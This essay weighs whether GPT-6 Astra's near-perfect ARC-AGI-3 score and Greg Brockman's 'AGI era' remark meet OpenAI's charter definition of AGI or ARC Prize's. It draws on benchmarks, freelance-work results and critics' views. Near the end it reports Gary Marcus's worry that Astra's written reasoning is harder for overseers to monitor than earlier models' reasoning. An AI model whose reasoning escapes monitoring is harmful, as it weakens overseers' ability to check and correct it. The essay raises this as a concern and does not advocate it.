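The result doesn't by itself support "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. On a test made of real freelance projects, Astra's work was as good as a human professional's only about a fifth of the time. ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of learning new skills, but it treats success on its games as a requirement for AGI, not as proof of it. Greg Brockman's reasons for the remark had little to do with the score.

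### What did Brockman say?

"Welcome to the AGI era" was Brockman's closing line at the press briefing on September 3. He had been more cautious before that. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also suggested that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) cites the Washington Post as reporting that Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, but said, "I think we're there."

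Brockman's main reason was computer use. According to Franzen, he argued that companies have had to write a separate connection for every program they want an AI agent to work with, although those programs already have interfaces for people. A model that can read a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse can at least attempt any job that a person does on a computer. OpenAI's researchers had discussed such an agent since the company's earliest days, and Brockman thought Astra was the first to use a computer in an extremely useful way. Forlini reports that he also said he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

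None of these reports quotes Brockman giving ARC-AGI-3 as a reason for his remark. The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score", which overstates the connection. But Brockman announced on X, the same day as his remark, that Astra had saturated the test, and the score probably made the remark sound more plausible.

### Was it an official declaration?

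Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was speaking for himself. In the main text of its launch post, OpenAI uses "AGI" only in the name of the benchmark. Franzen's article reports that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but it supports this with Brockman's remarks.

Shortly before the briefing, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but said declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence.

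A declaration of AGI would once have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which has invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, the companies' earlier agreements would have ended Microsoft's commercial access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, and they let OpenAI's non-profit board decide when that was. The Information reported that one agreement defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits.

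By September 2026 this had changed. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI could therefore talk about AGI without cutting off its largest partner. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. OpenAI's claim is weaker evidence than it would have been if it had legal consequences, though it could still be true.

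Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further than OpenAI and wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. Neither Huang nor Brockman is a disinterested judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Two definitions of AGI

Journalists judged Brockman's remark by different definitions of AGI. Franzen quoted OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini recalled a stricter version, in which the system has to do *all* such work at least as well as people. The Next Web used another of OpenAI's definitions, systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

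Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's definition involves a value judgement. It also puts economic productivity ahead of things like care and ethical judgement. The other definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat, or at what. Johnson also asked what tools, memory or other support the system may use, and the gap between Astra's two scores shows how much this support can matter.

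The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that had learned most office jobs from huge amounts of training data, but couldn't pick up an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon, might well count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under ARC Prize's definition.

| | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
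| What the system must do | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently |
| Evidence that would support the claim | Better results than human workers across more than half of the economy's work, with little supervision | Success on many unfamiliar kinds of task, and repeated failure to find one that people learn more efficiently |
| Evidence that would count against it | Worse results than human workers in most kinds of work | One skill that people can learn and the system can't |

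Showing that a system fails the second definition is much easier than showing that it meets it, because no finite set of tests can cover every skill. The charter's definition is less demanding, since "most" allows many exceptions, but it requires a comparison with human workers that few benchmarks include.

### Does Astra meet the charter's definition?

OpenAI's own test for roughly this question, GDPval, consists of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals judge a model's finished work against a person's. But OpenAI didn't report a GDPval score for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found the omission odd, given the charter's definition of AGI. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* noted that OpenAI's announcement still didn't include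 one.

OpenAI's launch post doesn't explain the omission. One possible reason is that Astra didn't improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, it scored slightly lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. A good score wouldn't have settled whether Astra is AGI, because a job involves more than a series of well-specified tasks. But it would have measured something closer to the charter's definition of AGI than anything OpenAI published.

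OpenAI reported results on other tests of professional work instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a forum announcement, claims that Astra leads on three benchmarks "for computer workflow tasks across professions". On one of them, Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored 59.3%. The launch table compares Astra's scores with those of other models but not with people's, so it can't show that Astra outperforms humans. The customer endorsements in the launch post don't show this either. For example, the legal software company Harvey called Astra a significant improvement over Sol on complex legal tasks, but gave no measured comparison with lawyers.

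The Remote Labor Index does make a comparison with people. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. In its November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic gave these scores:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as by a professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |
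| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |

The score includes ties, so Astra outperformed the professional on at most about 21% of the projects. This is strong evidence that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its own Opus 5.5 got about the same score, so the table doesn't look biased against Astra.

Freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, so the 21% may not hold for other work. Astra might do better at other office work, or worse at jobs that require a body. Like any agent's score, the 21% also depends on the software around the model, which another developer might improve. But Astra would have to more than double its score to reach 50%.

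The scores are rising quickly, though. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. About a year later, Fable 5.2 completed more than 16 times as many. If this continues, a model could pass half of the projects fairly soon. By this measure, Brockman announced the AGI era too early, and a rival's model came closer to the threshold than his did.

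It is also uncertain whether Astra is "highly autonomous". According to Franzen, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that people would delegate more complex work and direct it "at a much higher level". In Codex, Astra makes sensible assumptions when the user doesn't answer a routine question, but waits for a reply before consequential decisions. OpenAI chose that behaviour partly for safety, so it is weak evidence of how well Astra would cope alone.

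### Does it meet ARC Prize's definition?

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

The foundation's main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world, with fixed goals and no element of chance. Much of what people learn is different. Someone learning to manage a restaurant, for example, has to cope with customers who change their minds and deliveries that sometimes don't come, and decide what counts as a good result. A model could master every ARC-AGI-3 game and still be bad at this kind of learning.

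Passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill that people can learn. People can learn these games, so a system that can't isn't AGI. But a system that can learn them may still be unable to learn other skills that people can. ARC Prize describes its tests as measures of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and other gaps may remain after a system passes one test.

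GPT-5.6 Sol's high score on ARC-AGI-2 illustrates this. The older test couldn't detect the weakness that ARC-AGI-3 exposed, so the score might have looked like strong evidence of general ability. Astra may likewise have some other weakness that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't detect.

Under the definition, the search for new tests should stop once nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than the machine. That answers anyone on Brockman's side who objects that no system would ever qualify because ARC Prize can always design another test. But ARC Prize will have to choose its next test carefully. Its plans for ARC-AGI-4 centre on invention, and if most people couldn't solve those tasks either, a model's failure wouldn't show that it falls short of human ability.

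Whether Astra meets the second half of the definition, "as efficiently as a human can", depends on how efficiency is measured. ARC Prize accepts that Astra, with Provider Adapter, matched and surpassed human efficiency in the number of actions it needed. But it cost far more, at about $342 per game compared with $12.78 for a human tester. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity costs about 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $342 is roughly half a million times that, but the comparison is unfair because OpenAI's prices cover much more than electricity.

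ARC Prize prefers to count actions because they show how much experience a player needs to learn a game, but the count leaves out the experience Astra gained in training. François Chollet hinted at this problem when ARC-AGI-3 came out. He expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and that its speed would surprise many people.

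If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the score is weaker evidence of its ability to learn other skills. OpenAI's assurance that it didn't target the test covers only the two harness settings, not the training. No public evidence shows that OpenAI targeted the test in training, but outsiders can't rule it out. Chollet's revised forecast is evidence of fast progress, but not a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

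### The case for Brockman

The best argument for Brockman is that Astra improved at almost everything OpenAI measured. OpenAI's launch table has 38 rows with scores for both Astra and Sol, and Astra did better in all of them. Some of the gains are very large:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reading printed sheet music (1 is perfect) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
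| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work at a computer's command line | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding the right item on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| LifeSciBench | Life-science research tasks | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Training for one narrow skill seems unlikely to explain gains in both sheet-music reading and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. But the gains are uneven, as the last row shows, and Artificial Analysis found several areas where Astra did worse than Sol. A model can also improve on an earlier one without matching people.

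Astra's mathematical results are better evidence of ability beyond the human level, because they go past what mathematicians had achieved. The first concerns how close together prime numbers can be. Some neighbouring primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by only 2, but primes become rarer among larger numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. For unusually large gaps between primes, Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years.

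These results go beyond anything in ARC-AGI-3, where the designers know the solution to every game. In the launch post, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, the group that runs FrontierMath, called the story "end of one era, start of another". But mathematicians make up a tiny part of the workforce, so the proofs barely help answer the charter's question about *most* work. They also don't show that Astra can learn every skill, since a person can prove a famous theorem and still drive badly.

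Astra may also have contributed to AI development, though the evidence is indirect. Fried reports that it was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If models now do a substantial share of the work of building their successors, it would be reasonable to say a new era has begun, whether or not any of them is AGI.

This is close to the most defensible reading of Brockman's words. If AGI arrives in pieces, an "AGI era" could begin before any single system meets a definition of AGI. Read this way, the remark is plausible but very hard to disprove. "I think we're there" is a stronger claim, and it requires a definition that Astra satisfies.

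### Marcus's challenge

On launch day, Gary Marcus disputed Brockman's claim in a post where he also praised Astra's symbolic models. He called its success on the test impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI". He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best in fields where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had given an early look to enthusiasts but not to sceptics, which he considered good marketing but often misleading.

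The evidence since then mostly supports his prediction. Astra did extremely well on mathematics, software exploits and puzzle games, which all have clear criteria for success. It did much worse on freelance projects, where a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. This weakness seems to be temporary, since Fable 5.2 doubled Astra's score on those projects about two months later. That is the best defense of Brockman's claim, but it concerns where AI is heading, and his claim was about Astra.

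A day after the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Pause OpenAI, now* that he still thought Astra probably wasn't AGI. By then he was more worried about OpenAI's judgement than about imminent AGI, partly because Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, went further, telling Information Age that there were bound to be trivial tasks an eight-year-old could manage and Astra couldn't. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found any. Under ARC Prize's definition, one such task would be enough to show that Astra isn't AGI. Walsh also thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because "general" covers too much.

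Johnson's objection is different. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Without such a definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument only supports calling the claim unproven. The freelance results support the stronger conclusion that Astra falls short of the charter's definition.

### Would the conclusion differ if only the 62.7% existed?

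The conclusion about the charter wouldn't change. Neither score is much evidence of how well the model does paid work, and Astra's freelance results and mathematical proofs would be the same.

Under ARC Prize's definition, neither score would establish that Astra is AGI, but for different reasons. With the 99.9%, Astra passes a necessary test, but what else it can learn remains an open question. If the 62.7% were its only score, it would fail that test, which would be a direct reason to deny that it is AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. Yet ARC Prize also wrote that Astra "clears this bar", referring to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was built to test. The two statements are compatible only if Astra has those abilities but can't use them reliably when it has to keep its own notes.

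This failure would be weaker evidence than it sounds. The average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate, but that doesn't mean people lack general intelligence. People can usually learn a game with more time or help, and Astra solved nearly all of the games once it could keep its reasoning.

Without the 99.9% score, public reaction might have changed more than the conclusion. OpenAI couldn't have advertised a saturated benchmark, and Kamradt couldn't have written that Astra had effectively reached human parity on it. Brockman could still have talked about computer use and closed the briefing with the same words.
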